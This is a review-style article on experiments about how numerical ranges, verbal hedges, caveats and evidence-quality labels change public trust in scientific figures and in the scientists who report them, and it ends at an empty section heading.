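# How hedged and numerically uncertain scientific claims affect audience trust

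## What hedging, uncertainty and trust mean in these studies

Scientists are seldom certain of what they report. Measurements have margins of error, forecasts come with probabilities, and experts disagree. Research on uncertainty communication examines how audiences respond when scientists tell them about this uncertainty, particularly whether people believe the finding less or think less of the scientist.

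Many scientists and officials suspect that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent and gives critics something to attack. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) describe this tacit assumption in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, and contrast it with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that openness might build trust. They also say that leaving out uncertainty can do harm, and cite the dossier on Iraq's weapons that the British government published in September 2002. The intelligence assessments behind it contained warnings about the limits of the evidence, but the public version left them out or blurred them. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no active weapons of mass destruction, and the official Butler Review called the unclear warnings a serious weakness.

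### Kinds of uncertainty and ways of wording them

In an invented example, a scientist claims that "a daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points in people over 60." A more cautious scientist could phrase this claim in any of these five ways.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hedge | "A daily half-hour walk may lower blood pressure by 6 points in people over 60." |
| Numerical range | "A daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points (range 2 to 10) in people over 60." |
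| Probability | "There is an 80% chance that a daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure in people over 60." |
| Stated gap | "A daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points in people over 60, but nobody has followed the walkers for longer than three months." |
| Disagreement | "A daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points in people over 60, though other research groups have found no change." |

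The most useful labels for such sentences come from *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020). Technical uncertainty is uncertainty stated as a quantity, which includes both the range and the probability. Deficient uncertainty is an admitted gap in knowledge, like the missing long-term follow-up. In one of their own experiments, Gustafson and Rice produced it by adding "although much remains unknown and more research is still needed" to a news article. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or studies. Scientific uncertainty, which few experiments have tested, is the general reminder that even the best current knowledge may change.

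A hedge is wording that weakens a claim without a number, such as "may", "suggests" or "could be higher or lower". Hedges are hard to classify by source of uncertainty, because a reader can't tell from "may" whether the problem is measurement error, missing data or disagreement between laboratories. Authors also use the term differently. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) count both words such as "might" and "could" (lexical hedging) and stated limitations such as a small sample (discourse-based hedging). Studies of "hedging" that reach different results may therefore have shown participants different kinds of wording.

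Researchers in this field also often distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more information could in principle resolve, such as uncertainty about how many tigers are in India today. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as with the next roll of a die. Some researchers use "epistemic" only for gaps in knowledge, but van der Bles and her co-authors include the sampling error in an unemployment figure, which Gustafson and Rice would call technical uncertainty.

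Wordings also differ in how much they reveal about the size of the doubt. In the 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues rank them on a nine-step scale. The top step is a full probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value. The next steps are, in order, summaries such as a 95% confidence interval, plain ranges, predefined categories ("likely" means 66 to 100% in climate reports), loose words like "roughly", lists of possibilities, and a bare admission that one could be wrong. The last two steps are not mentioning uncertainty and explicitly denying that there is any. The scale applies to direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the fact or number itself. Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the underlying evidence, and communicators mostly express it as a list of caveats.

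Some uncertainty cannot be expressed in numbers. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of uncertainty communication*, reviewed 413 experimental studies and graded the uncertainty in them by depth. Shallow uncertainty, as with a fair die, is measurable. With medium uncertainty, people can rank the possibilities by likelihood but cannot be more precise. With deep uncertainty, people can think of the possibilities but cannot attach meaningful probabilities to them. The review's example is the outbreak of future pandemics. Almost all the experiments dealt with the shallow end of this scale. This is a gap in the evidence, because the uncertainties that matter most for public decisions are often deep.

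### Trust in the claim and trust in the source

Trust in the claim is how reliable the audience thinks the number or finding is, and trust in the source is how competent and honest they think the person or organization making the claim is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, asked separately how reliable and trustworthy people found a number and how trustworthy they found the people who wrote the report. The answers can differ. For example, someone may think a weather service is excellent and still not rely on its forecast for three weeks ahead.

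Trusting a claim less can be the right response to learning that it is uncertain. One of the news texts in the 2020 experiments put a yearly fall in UK unemployment at 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. A reader who sees only the first number will probably take it as more or less exact. A reader who also sees the range learns that the true fall could be tiny or nearly twice as big, and should rely less on the 116,000 figure. Van der Bles and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for people who had never considered that the figure might be off to trust it less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, likewise hold that the size of the uncertainty should affect how accurate an audience thinks a number is.

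Communicators fear the other loss, that of trust in the source. Readers who conclude from the range that the statisticians are incompetent may discount the next figure too, even if it is solid. This seems unfair in most cases, because publishing a margin of error doesn't mean an office knows less than one that hides it. But a wide range can be a sign of poor work if a better survey was possible, and then the source deserves less trust. Participants who read a few sentences about a statistic have little information to tell these cases apart.

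Trust in the source also has several parts. Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, use a model from organisational research that bases trust on ability, benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity. They argue that admitting uncertainty may raise perceived integrity but lower perceived competence, at least for some people. They cite work by the risk researchers Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, in which some respondents found an agency more honest for giving a range but also worried more about its competence.

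A single question about trust can hide opposite effects on its parts. If a range raises ratings of honesty by 0.3 points and lowers ratings of competence by 0.3 points, an experimenter who asks only "how trustworthy is this source?" could easily find no change. Some questionnaires measure the parts separately. The inventory in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* has six items on expertise and four on integrity, and *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* used twelve items on competence, benevolence, integrity and openness. But many of the experiments on uncertainty ask only one question about trust. This may lose less information than it seems to, because audiences don't always separate the parts either. When van der Bles and colleagues had readers of the BBC News website rate the statisticians behind an unemployment figure, ratings of competence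 and trustworthiness correlated at 0.80, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

### Calibration and weight of advice

Trust ratings don't show whether a speaker deserves trust. Judging that requires measuring calibration, which is how closely the speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 70% confidence and seven come true, she is well calibrated at that level. If all ten come true, she was underconfident, and if only four do, she was overconfident. Ranges can be tested the same way. About nine of every ten ranges given at 90% confidence should contain the true value.

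Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A person who answers "50%" to every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. Ten forecasts are also far too few to judge calibration by. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time will get exactly seven out of ten only about 27% of the time, and will get five or fewer about 15% of the time, by luck. An audience that hears one scientist make one claim has even less evidence, and can rely on the confidence heuristic, the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

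Another group of studies looks at what people do with advice instead of asking them how they feel about the adviser. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

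For example, a participant guessing the distance between two towns first estimates 150 kilometres. The adviser says 170, and her final estimate is 166. She has moved 16 of the 20 kilometres towards the advice, so its weight is 16/20 = 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it.

People tend to move their estimates less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, they moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description suggested a poor adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one.

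The measure needs a numerical answer, so it can't be used for a claim like "this chemical is safe". It also can't be calculated when the first estimate already equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Nor does it show why a participant changed her estimate. She might split the difference because she thinks the adviser is honest but no better informed than she is, or because she thinks he is highly expert but slightly dishonest.

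### How a typical experiment works

In a first study between March and May 2020, for example, Kerr and colleagues showed 10,519 people in twelve countries a short text about COVID-19. It put the share of infected people aged 70 to 80 who need hospital care at about 17%. One group read only this text, the control message, which had no added statement of uncertainty. A second group read the same text with "(range between 10% and 34%)" after the figure. A third group read an extra sentence instead of the range: "There is some uncertainty about that percentage, it could be somewhat higher or lower."

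The researchers assigned people to the three texts at random. Some participants will have been suspicious of experts, frightened, or good at statistics, but random assignment spreads such people roughly evenly across large groups. If the average answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the difference is therefore due to the wording. Everyone rated the number and the people responsible for it on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated how certain the number seemed, to check that they had noticed the wording. Researchers have no agreed way of asking about this. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), a survey of the field's methods, lists 68 different measures from 58 studies.

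Experiments are good at testing cause and effect but less good at reproducing real conditions. Participants usually read one short text from a source they have no history with, then answer questions within minutes. Most experiments also vary the wording but not the speaker. Of the studies Lammers and colleagues reviewed, 304 examined the format of the uncertainty and only 14 examined the characteristics of the communicator.

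To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into a standardised effect size, usually *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. In the first 2020 experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, average trust in the number was 4.52 in the control group and 3.51 in a group told that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The difference is 1.01 points and the standard deviation was about 1.35, so *d* is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

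Another way to picture *d* is to draw one person at random from each group and compare their ratings. With no effect, each is equally likely to give the higher one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the control participant's rating is higher about 56 times in 100 when *d* is 0.2, and about 70 times when *d* is 0.75.

Many of these experiments end in a null result, meaning that chance could explain the difference between the groups. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, count 23 such results among 28 studies. An experiment can easily produce a null result even when the wording has a real effect. In the same first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a third group saw a numerical range, and its average trust in the number was 4.31, against the control group's 4.52. The 95% confidence interval for that difference,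 roughly the values that fit the data, ran from a fall of 0.43 points to a rise of 0.01. The interval included zero, so the result was null. When the researchers pooled all four of their online experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, with a *d* of 0.15 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. The effect was probably present in the first experiment but too small for one experiment to detect reliably. The researchers calculated that their third and fourth experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2, so they were more likely to miss a smaller one.

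A null result is more informative when its interval is narrower. In the same comparison, trust in the source was 0.03 points higher with the range (interval −0.18 to 0.24). A drop of half a point on the seven-point scale is therefore very unlikely, but a drop of a tenth of a point is quite possible.

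## Experiments on numerical ranges and verbal hedges

Two large sets of experiments directly compare numerical ranges with vague words. Overlapping teams centred on the University of Cambridge ran both, using similar wordings and questions, so the results are easy to compare but aren't fully independent evidence.

### Official statistics

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 participants. The first experiment had 1,122 participants and used three texts, which gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000, the number of tigers left in India as 2,226, and the rise in global temperature since 1880 as 0.85°C. The control group saw only the number. A second group also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" for unemployment or 1,945 to 2,491 for tigers. Instead of a range,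 the third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower".

Both additions made the number seem less certain, but the vague sentence had a much larger effect. Average perceived uncertainty was 4.14 for the number alone, 4.78 with the range and 5.82 with the vague sentence. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the number by about a full point on the seven-point scale (see the previous section). Trust in the report's writers fell less, from 4.55 with the number alone to 4.19 with the vague sentence, and barely changed with the range (4.58). People reacted similarly to all three topics, even though the British public disagrees far more about climate change than about tigers.

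In a follow-up with 877 people, the researchers varied the size of the uncertainty around the unemployment figure. They halved or doubled the width of the range and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". This made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Trust in the number was a little higher with the small uncertainty than with the original (4.06 against 3.75), and so was trust in the source (4.34 against 4.01). But trust was no lower with the large uncertainty than with the original, which is odd if people were considering the size of the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had nothing to compare the range with. Few people know whether a spread of 142,000 around a figure of 1.5 million is large for an unemployment survey.

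A further 1,200 people read a short news article reporting that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000 in a year. The researchers wrote seven versions that expressed some uncertainty and compared each with a version that expressed none.

| Wording | Trust in the number, compared with "fell by 116,000" |
|---|---|
| "by an estimated 116,000" | No detectable change (+0.13) |
| "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | No detectable change (−0.10) |
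| "there is a range around this figure: could be somewhat higher or lower" | No detectable change (−0.37) |
| "there is some uncertainty around this figure: It could be somewhat higher or lower" | Fell by about half a point |
| "by between 17,000 and 215,000" | Fell by about half a point |
| "by 116,000 (±99,000)" | Fell by about half a point |
| "by an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | Fell by about half a point |

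Trust did not depend simply on whether uncertainty was expressed in numbers or words. "±99,000" gives the same information as "range between 17,000 and 215,000", but it lowered trust as much as the vague sentence did. Leaving out the central estimate of 116,000 lowered trust just as much. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers who saw it thought the number no less certain than the control group did, so they probably didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. With only about 150 people per version, the differences between rows are imprecise. The range given with the central estimate appeared not to lower trust, but its confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.56 points to a rise of 0.36, so it could also have lowered trust by half a point. Compared with the plain article, none of the seven versions detectably changed trust in the source, the civil servants responsible for the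 figures.

The last online experiment was about immigration, which divides the British public more than unemployment figures do. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 1,050 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and region. The text gave net migration from the EU in 2017 as 101,000, and the range was 68,000 to 132,000. Adding that "there is uncertainty around the exact figure—it could be higher or lower" reduced trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28. The range caused no significant fall, and this time neither did the "±" format. No wording detectably changed trust in the civil servants.

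People with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the number and the civil servants less to begin with, but the uncertainty affected them no differently from everyone else.

### A live test on the BBC News website

On 15 October 2019, the researchers ran a similar comparison on a real news story. The BBC randomly showed readers one of three versions of its article on the UK labour market. In the plain version, unemployment "unexpectedly rose to 3.9%". In the second it rose to "an estimated 3.9%", and in the third to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A link below the opening paragraph invited readers to take a two-minute survey, and the final sample was 1,531 people.

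Readers who saw the range rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than readers of the plain version did (3.56 against 3.31). The two groups did not differ detectably in their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

The BBC result is reassuring about ranges because people were reading actual news, not a text written for an experiment. But the test can't show whether vague words do harm outside the laboratory, because its only verbal version used the word "estimated", which participants in the online experiments hadn't taken as a sign of uncertainty either. About three quarters of the BBC readers were men, all had chosen to click on a survey link, and they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at an average of 5.28 out of 7. People who distrust official statistics might react differently, and probably few of them clicked on the link.

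### COVID-19 figures in twelve countries

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in twelve countries, using the text on hospital care for older COVID-19 patients described in the previous section. Trust in the 17% figure averaged 4.28 in the control group and was 0.15 points lower with the range and 0.26 points lower with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who produced the figure was 0.06 points lower with the range, a difference that chance could explain, and 0.12 points lower with the vague sentence.

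In this experiment, the evidence that vague words lower trust in a source more than a range does is weaker than the usual summary suggests. That summary says a range slightly lowers trust in the number only, while vague words lower trust in both the number and its source. It correctly describes which effects were statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the range's effect on trust in the source ran from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 0.01. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap of 0.06 points between the range and the vague sentence is about as large as its margin of error.

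Overall trust in the figure differed between countries, but the effects of the wording varied surprisingly little. The exception was South Korea, where the range lowered trust in the figure more than elsewhere. Discomfort with uncertainty does not seem to explain this. South Korea scores very high on a well-known index of how uncomfortable a society is with uncertainty, but Japan and France also score high, and the range had no unusual effect there.

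Kerr and colleagues then tested whether forecasts differ from statements about the present. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 people in the UK an average number of daily COVID-19 deaths. Half saw the past week's figure, about 555 (range 439 to 698), and the others saw a forecast for the coming week, about 591 (range 371 to 1,081). Again, some people saw the number alone, some the range and some a vague sentence.

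Trust in the number was 4.12 in the control group. It fell to 3.76 with the vague sentence but was 4.23 with the range, not significantly different from the control group. Neither wording affected trust in the source. The pattern was the same for forecasts and current figures, even though the forecast's range was nearly three times as wide. Oddly, people who saw the range rated the number no less certain than people who saw no range, so the range may have left trust intact partly because it didn't make people more doubtful.

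The table below gives the effects from both sets in standard deviations so that they can be compared. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

| Experiments | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Vague sentence: trust in number | Vague sentence: trust in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.03* | −0.55 | −0.21 |
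| Kerr and colleagues, twelve countries | −0.11 | −0.04* | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | +0.07* | none detected | −0.25 | none detected |

The most consistent result is that the vague sentence lowered trust in the number, although the effect was about three times as large in the pooled British experiments as in the twelve-country experiment. Its effect on trust in the source was small and unreliable. Only the opening experiment by van der Bles and colleagues and the twelve-country experiment found one on their own. An effect of 0.09 is so small that a randomly chosen reader of the plain text would rate the source higher than a randomly chosen reader of the vague text only about 53 times in 100.

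### Climate projections

In neither set of experiments did admitting uncertainty raise trust. In some experiments on climate projections, it did.

Joslyn and LeClerc (2016), in *Climate Projections and Uncertainty Communication*, start from the idea that some people are sceptical about climate change because they hear different estimates from different scientists and wrongly conclude that scientists disagree about whether the climate is changing at all. A range might correct this by presenting the differences as uncertainty about how much and how soon the climate will change. Joslyn and LeClerc found that people trusted projections more when they came with a range.

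LeClerc (2014) posted a questionnaire on a Pacific Northwest weather blog in August 2012 and analysed answers from 784 people for *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation under Joslyn. All of them read that by some future year temperatures would be 3°F higher, and sea levels 6 inches higher, than their 20th-century averages. About half also read that there was a 90% chance of a temperature rise between 2°F and 4°F and a 90% chance of a sea-level rise between 3 and 9 inches. Average trust in the scientists' estimate, on a six-point scale, was higher with the range than without it, at 3.82 against 3.62 for temperature and 3.77 against 3.52 for sea level.

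These gains are about 0.15 and 0.19 standard deviations. In the experiments on official statistics, ranges reduced trust in the number by about as much.

This result has limitations. The readers of a weather blog presumably know more about forecasts than most people, and 93% of them expected warming. The projections were also somewhat artificial. LeClerc randomly varied the target year among 2015, 2025, 2050 and 2100 but kept the size of the rise the same, so some people read in 2012 that the full 3°F would arrive by 2015. A range might help such an unrealistic projection more than a realistic one.

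*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (Howe, MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019) used a better sample, 1,174 adults representative of the US population. All of them read that scientists expected the oceans to rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Some read only this, some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and some read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the participants then also read, "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways," so there were six different messages.

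Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher when they were given both the best and the worst case than when they were given the 4-foot estimate alone. Adding the storm-surge statement lowered the share by almost 13 points, leaving it 4.9 points below the share with the estimate alone. The researchers found the same pattern across education levels and political parties.

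Howe and her colleagues conclude that audiences trust scientists more when they express uncertainty with limits (1 to 7 feet) and less when they express it without them. This may be right, but the storm-surge statement also mentions only ways in which things could get worse, whereas the range includes a mild outcome. The statement came with further text about more intense storms driving water farther inland. People who lost trust may have thought the scientists were trying to frighten them. SciComm Bites' *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* reports a similar guess from the researchers, that the statement draws attention to the worst case. A fairer comparison would use an unpredictable factor that could make the outcome better or worse.

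The groups were also fairly small. If the six messages went to equal numbers of people, each group had just under 200. With groups that size, chance alone can easily shift the gap between two of them by several percentage points.

Ranges helped with sea levels but not with unemployment or COVID-19 deaths, plausibly because people already know that nobody can predict sea levels to the foot a century ahead. In a post about the study, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe points out that people who read a forecast of 67°F already expect the temperature to be near 67, not exactly 67. To people who expect uncertainty about sea levels, a bare "4 feet" may sound overconfident, while a range matches what they already believed. Someone who has never thought about how statisticians count the unemployed doesn't expect uncertainty, so a range gives them a new reason for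 doubt. This would also explain why the range didn't help the COVID-19 forecast, since an exact figure can seem possible only a week ahead. But this explanation is a guess made after the results were in, and the studies also differ in their topics, scales and samples, any of which could be the reason.

### Margins of error in Norway and the United States

In most of the experiments so far, the main message held across the whole range. Unemployment fell, whether by 17,000 or 215,000, and the sea rises, whether by 1 foot or 7. An exception was the BBC article, which reported a rise in unemployment from 3.8% to 3.9%. Its range was 3.7% to 4.1%, so the rate might not have risen at all. Many research findings are just as uncertain, with margins of error that include an effect in the opposite direction.

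In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) wrote six summaries of a real trial of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The trial's results suggested that glasses may reduce the risk a little, but they were also compatible with a small increase. The researchers randomly assigned the summaries to people who didn't normally wear glasses, and analysed answers from 452 people in Norway and 543 in the United States. Three of the summaries showed the margin of error. The summaries also differed in whether and how they described the overall quality of the evidence, which is a type of caveat.

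Participants said whether the text seemed "a trustworthy summary of what is known" about glasses and COVID-19. In Norway, fewer people agreed when they saw the margin of error, and the drop was clearest when the summary also described the weak evidence in plain language. In the United States, the drop was much smaller, and chance could explain it.

This difference may reflect the wording rather than something about Norwegians, because the two groups didn't read quite the same text. The English "may reduce" became "kan muligens redusere" in Norwegian, roughly "can possibly reduce". Norwegian readers therefore saw a stronger hedge even before the margin of error added more uncertainty. Holst and colleagues attribute several other differences between the countries to translation.

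The Norwegian drop could also be due to chance. Each summary had only 71 to 80 Norwegian readers, and trustworthiness was one of twelve secondary questions. Comparing five summaries with the plainest one on twelve questions in two countries makes 120 comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, about six of these would look significant even if the wording had no effect. The Norwegian result is therefore weak evidence that margins of error reduce trust when they include zero, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

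The results are much clearer on whether readers understood the margin. Of the 504 people who saw it, only 27% chose the correct reading, that glasses may reduce the risk a little but might increase it a little, compared with 2% of those who didn't see it. Adding the margin to the plain-language summary also led some readers to call the evidence "very unsure" when the researchers considered it only more unsure than sure. If people often misread ranges in this way, a finding that ranges barely affect trust doesn't show that people understood and accepted the uncertainty, because some may not have taken it in.

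### Why vague words might cost more than numbers

Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that precision itself reassures readers, because exact limits suggest that the scientist has measured something and so keep the admission of uncertainty from looking like incompetence. This fits with *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a study of climate-model projections, which describes how audiences prefer precise information while communicators prefer to be vague.

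None of these experiments tested this idea directly, and some of the evidence does not fit it. "±99,000" is the most technical-looking of the formats, so it should have made the statisticians look especially competent. But trust in them was among the lowest with this format, and significantly lower than with the word "estimated". The BBC survey did measure perceived competence, and the range made no difference to it, but no group in that survey read the full vague sentence for comparison.

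Individual reactions to ranges also vary, so an average effect close to zero can include both favourable and unfavourable reactions. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes Branden Johnson's re-analysis of several older studies, in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Another explanation is that a range limits how wrong the claim can be. Unlike "it could be higher or lower," "between 68,000 and 132,000" rules out a million. Kerr and colleagues connect this to ambiguity aversion, people's well-documented preference for known risks over unknown ones. If this explanation is correct, narrow ranges should reassure people more than wide ones. The follow-up on unemployment gave this prediction little support, since doubling the range did not reduce trust further. That may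 only be because people can't judge the width of an unfamiliar range. The storm-surge result fits the explanation better, but the added statement was also more alarming.

Vague words may also reduce trust by sounding evasive, but this explains at most a small part of the effect. A listener could reasonably think that a statistician who knows a figure is uncertain must have some idea by how much, and is choosing not to say. That should mainly reduce trust in the source, but the vague sentence consistently reduced trust in the number more. None of these experiments measured whether the source seemed to be hiding something.

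The simplest possible explanation is that the vague sentence makes people think the number is more uncertain, and they trust it less for that reason alone. Van der Bles and colleagues tested only this explanation statistically. In their immigration experiment, differences in perceived uncertainty could account for the whole effect of admitting uncertainty on trust. However, the analysis was exploratory, and it compared messages that admitted uncertainty with messages that didn't, rather than comparing ranges with words. The questions about uncertainty and trust were also very similar, so someone who had just called a number "uncertain" was likely to call it "unreliable" too, whatever caused the first answer.

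A rough comparison of the published averages suggests that greater perceived uncertainty probably explains much of the difference in trust between ranges and vague words, but it may not explain all of it. In the pooled online experiments, the vague sentence raised perceived uncertainty about twice as much as the range did (0.88 against 0.43 standard deviations), but it lowered trust in the number nearly four times as much (0.55 against 0.15). If trust depended only on perceived uncertainty, and in proportion to it, the loss should have been about twice as large. The proportions roughly fit in the twelve-country experiment, where the vague sentence had about 2.2 times the range's effect on perceived uncertainty and about 1.7 times its effect on trust in the number.

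Part of the difference may come from how noticeable the uncertainty was. The range was usually a few digits in brackets, which a hurried reader can skip, while the vague version was usually a whole clause or sentence containing the word "uncertainty". A better experiment would show everyone the sentence "There is some uncertainty around this figure" and give half of them the range as well. If the range still protected trust, this would be good evidence that the numbers themselves help.

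## Experiments on caveats, weak evidence and expert disagreement

A range around an unemployment figure shows readers how far off the number could be. Scientists also have doubts that a range doesn't capture, for example because a study had few patients, some data are missing, or other experts read the same evidence differently. Experimenters usually test such caveats in news articles.

### Who admits the limits

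Jensen (2008) compared cancer news with and without caveats in *Scientific uncertainty in news coverage of cancer research*. When the study's own scientists admitted its limitations in an article, readers rated them as more honest and open and trusted the journalist more, according to Hendriks and Jucks (2020) in *Does Scientific Uncertainty in News Articles Affect Readers’ Trust and Decision-Making?* The caveats didn't change how expert the scientists seemed. Credibility fell when scientists not involved in the study voiced the doubts.

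Jensen's participants came from a university. In 2018, Ratcliff, Jensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger and more varied sample. Caveats again made the journalist more credible, but this time they did not make the scientists more credible.

Ratcliff and Wicke (2022), in *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*, examined whether it matters who acknowledges the uncertainty. They adapted a Newsweek article about newly discovered genetic markers for depression into four versions. Each version presented the discovery as either certain or uncertain, through comments from either the study's authors or outside scientists. One of the uncertain comments said that more research was needed to know whether the markers would lead to better prevention and treatment.

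On average, presenting the discovery as certain or uncertain made little difference. But Torres Vera reports in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, a summary of the study, that the news was more credible when the authors admitted the uncertainty themselves, and that the research was least credible when outsiders pointed it out. If this is right, scientists who expect critics to raise a limitation do better to mention it first.

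Journalists may also leave out caveats for fear of boring people. This fear seems exaggerated, since Bott, Bratton and colleagues found in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* that readers understood the caution and were no less interested in the story.

### Why a caveat might raise trust

Attribution theory, which is about how people explain each other's behaviour, suggests why a caveat could increase trust. Listeners discount a claim if they think the speaker has a motive to slant it. A car dealer who praises a car may just want to sell it. If he adds that the gearbox is worn, the wish to sell can't explain the remark, so the buyer has more reason to believe his other claims. Scientists also gain from making their results sound impressive, so admitting a weakness should make them look less biased.

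Researchers in the Netherlands tested this explanation with 88 students and recent graduates. Everyone read two short medical news articles. In one, the doctor who led the study named two of its limitations and urged caution. In the other, the doctor made two positive remarks about the study and called it a breakthrough. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the cautious doctor 26 for bias and 76 for trustworthiness, and the enthusiastic doctor 52 and 55. They said they would give about €4.60 out of ten euros to the cautious doctor's research and about €3.30 to the enthusiastic doctor's. Statistically, the difference in perceived bias could account for about 15 of the 21 extra points for trustworthiness.

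The 21-point gain in trust is far larger than in any experiment described so far. Some of it may reflect distrust of boasting, because the experiment compared caveats with a doctor boasting about his own work rather than with one who simply didn't mention limitations.

Participants also read both articles, which made the contrast obvious. People who read the enthusiastic article first offered the cautious doctor about €1.80 more, while those who read the cautious article first offered him only about €0.70 more. Most other experiments show each person a single text. A similar comparison here, using only the first article each person read, shrinks the difference to about €0.60, which chance could easily explain.

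The evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive. Part of the trust questionnaire was about whether the scientist was biased, so it overlapped with the bias questionnaire. Even with better questions, people might call a scientist unbiased because they already trust him, rather than trust him because they think he is unbiased.

The theory fits the poor results when outsiders voice the caveat. An outside scientist gives up nothing by criticising someone else's study, so the authors get no credit for honesty. Readers may even suspect that the authors knew about the problem and kept quiet. The Dutch experiment included no outside scientist, so it can't confirm this.

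A caveat could increase trust in a scientist while weakening belief in the result. Similarly, in marketing research, advertisements that mention a product's flaws are more credible but make people less keen to buy it.

### Labels for weak evidence

Some organisations, such as those that write medical guidelines, label the evidence for a claim "high" or "low" quality instead of listing its weaknesses. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested such labels in three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK between April and July 2020. Everyone read an estimate of how many out of every 100 people in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. In April the estimate was 8. The control group read only the estimate, while the other groups also read one sentence about the quality of the evidence.

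The table shows how each sentence changed trust in the estimate, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group that chance could explain.

| Month | Quality of the evidence | Effect on trust in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Uncertain, because experts disagree | −0.24 |
| April | Uncertain, because of a lack of data | −0.28 |
| May | Uncertain, could be high or low | −0.36 |
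| May | Fairly certain, because experts agree | +0.24 |
| May | Fairly certain, because there is a lot of data | +0.13* |
| July | Low, no reason given | −0.31 |
| July | Low, because experts disagree | −0.23* |
| July | Low, because of a lack of data | −0.23* |
| July | Uncertain, could be high or low | −0.22* |
| July | High, no reason given | +0.16* |
| July | High, because experts agree | +0.18* |

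Unfavourable labels lowered trust in the estimate by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The July results with asterisks are similar in size to the April ones, but each July group had only about 300 people, half as many as in April. People also said they would rely less on the estimate in their own decisions, and that the government should rely less on it too, although these effects were usually a little smaller.

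People treated evidence of unknown quality much like evidence of low quality. This is pessimistic, because evidence whose quality "could be high or could be low" is on average better than evidence whose quality is definitely low. However, readers may reasonably suspect that someone who mentions that evidence might be poor has a reason for doing so.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that unfavourable labels lower trust more than favourable ones raise it, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In May, expert agreement raised trust by 0.24, as much as expert disagreement had lowered it in April. In July, the plain "low" label had a larger effect than the plain "high" label (0.31 against 0.16), but by a rough calculation, chance could explain the gap.

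If the asymmetry is real, a likely reason is that people assume a scientific-sounding number comes from good evidence unless told otherwise. They would then learn little from a "high" label but correct a mistaken assumption when they saw a "low" one. On this view, an organisation that leaves out the label when its evidence is weak gets more trust than it deserves.

These experiments can't show whether the labels harm trust in the source, because the text didn't say where the estimate came from.

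### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

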